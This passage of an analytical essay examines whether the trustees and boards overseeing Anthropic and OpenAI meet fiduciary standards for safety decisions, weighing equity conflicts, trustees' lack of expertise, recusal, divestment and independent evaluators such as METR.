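The LTBT's trustees come closer to meeting the sole-interest rule than almost anyone else at these companies. They have no equity, and their pay doesn't rise with the share price. But the trust's purpose requires them to make sure that Anthropic balances stockholders' interests with everyone else's, so they can't act solely for humanity even if they want to. Anthropic's board clearly fails the rule, because two of its members are founders with about $20 billion each at stake.

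OpenAI's mission-only duty is much closer than Anthropic's to the sole-interest rule, but it applies to people with conflicts. A court applying the strict rule would want directors like Bret Taylor, who also runs Sierra, to recuse themselves from any safety decision that could affect their own companies. A committee could satisfy the rule if its members had no such interests and it made the final decision. A steward would need both a duty like OpenAI's and people as disinterested as Anthropic's.

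The best-interest rule is easier to meet. OpenAI's committee is well placed to prove that a model's release was prudent, as long as it keeps a record of the evidence and of its members' interests. Anthropic's trust-elected directors could do the same, but only if they fill all four seats and own little or no stock. Either company would have to show its record to someone outside the company, because asking the public to assume that the reviewers did their work doesn't meet even this looser rule.

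### The cost of having no stake

People without a stake in a company often know less about it. Several members of the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had no equity, and they reportedly learned too little about his investments and explained too little to the staff. The LTBT may have a similar weakness. Of its four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one used to chair the Federal Reserve, and one studies astrophysics at Harvard. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. Mowshowitz writes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", even though Anthropic lists AI safety first among its trustees' areas of expertise.

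The ban on equity probably contributes to this, because many people who understand advanced models work for, and own shares in, the companies that build them. The trustees can ask for briefings, but managers decide much of what goes into them. Even the trustees' public comments can come through the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its own account of how well it is serving its mission, ends with about two pages from the LTBT.

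In the pension study described earlier, fund companies dropped their own weak funds at only 54% of the rate for other companies' funds. If a financial interest weakened a safety reviewer by the same amount, a reviewer with no stake would still do better unless ignorance made her miss at least 46% of the problems she would otherwise have caught. Nobody has measured either figure for an AI company. But 46% is a large handicap, and briefings, technical staff and outside tests could probably reduce it a good deal, while they could not remove a financial interest such as $20 billion of stock.

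Weak motivation is harder to fix. Companies give directors shares partly because someone with nothing to lose may not read the board papers. The LTBT's trustees answer mainly to one another, since they vote on each other's terms of office. The company and its larger long-term stockholders can enforce the trust in court, but most of them would lose money if the trustees became stricter. If the trustees are too lenient with the company, nobody who speaks for the public has a clear right to sue. Giving an attorney general that right would make the trustees' duty look much more like Daniel's.

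A trustee with no shares may also feel commercial pressure, because she wants the company to survive. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in commitments. Several of the company's suppliers are also investors. Their Class N shares carry no general vote, but their contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to influence a safety decision. Still, a trustee might approve a hurried release to avoid default. That risk is smaller for now, since Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a sale of shares to suppliers.

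Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the LTBT doesn't have to choose between delaying a model and protecting a charitable endowment it controls. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund for public benefit, but Kahn reports that the fund is separate from the trust.

### Recusal, divestment and outside evaluators

Recusal is the easiest remedy for a conflict, and it suits a conflict over one contract. If Altman stays out of every discussion of Helion, his stake can't directly affect the terms. But his colleagues still know what he would like them to do, and some may own shares in the same companies he does. Recusal is much less practical for someone with a large stake in the steward itself, such as an Anthropic founder, who would have very little left to do.

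Divestment, or selling or giving away the investment, removes the financial conflict from decisions the person makes afterwards. The American government relies on it heavily. Federal officials can face criminal charges for taking part in a matter that affects their own finances, so many sell shares when they take office. Tax law lets them postpone tax on the gain if they put the money into diversified funds or government bonds. Congress could offer the same deferral to people who make safety decisions at AI companies.

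Anthropic's founders could divest more easily than most, because Class F separates their votes from their wealth. A founder who gave away 98% of his shares would still have about $400 million of stock at the offering price, and would lose $8 million if the price fell 2%. He would still have a financial conflict, but one a fiftieth of its original size. Full divestment would leave only non-financial interests, such as pride in the company, loyalty to its staff and the wish to have been right.

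Outside evaluators help with a different problem, which is that the reviewers depend on management for information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic stated that it can't veto reports by the METR staff who have employee-like access, but can require narrow redactions. An LTBT trustee who reads such a report no longer has to take the executives' word for what a model can do. But METR can't stop a release, so its work is useful only if someone with that power is willing to act on it.

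Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. A testing company that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its findings, and an evaluator who may later apply for a job at the developer has the same conflict as a trustee who may become an executive. It would be safer if the trustees or the nonprofit's safety committee hired the evaluators, paid them from a fixed budget that management couldn't cut, and received the full report before the developer did.
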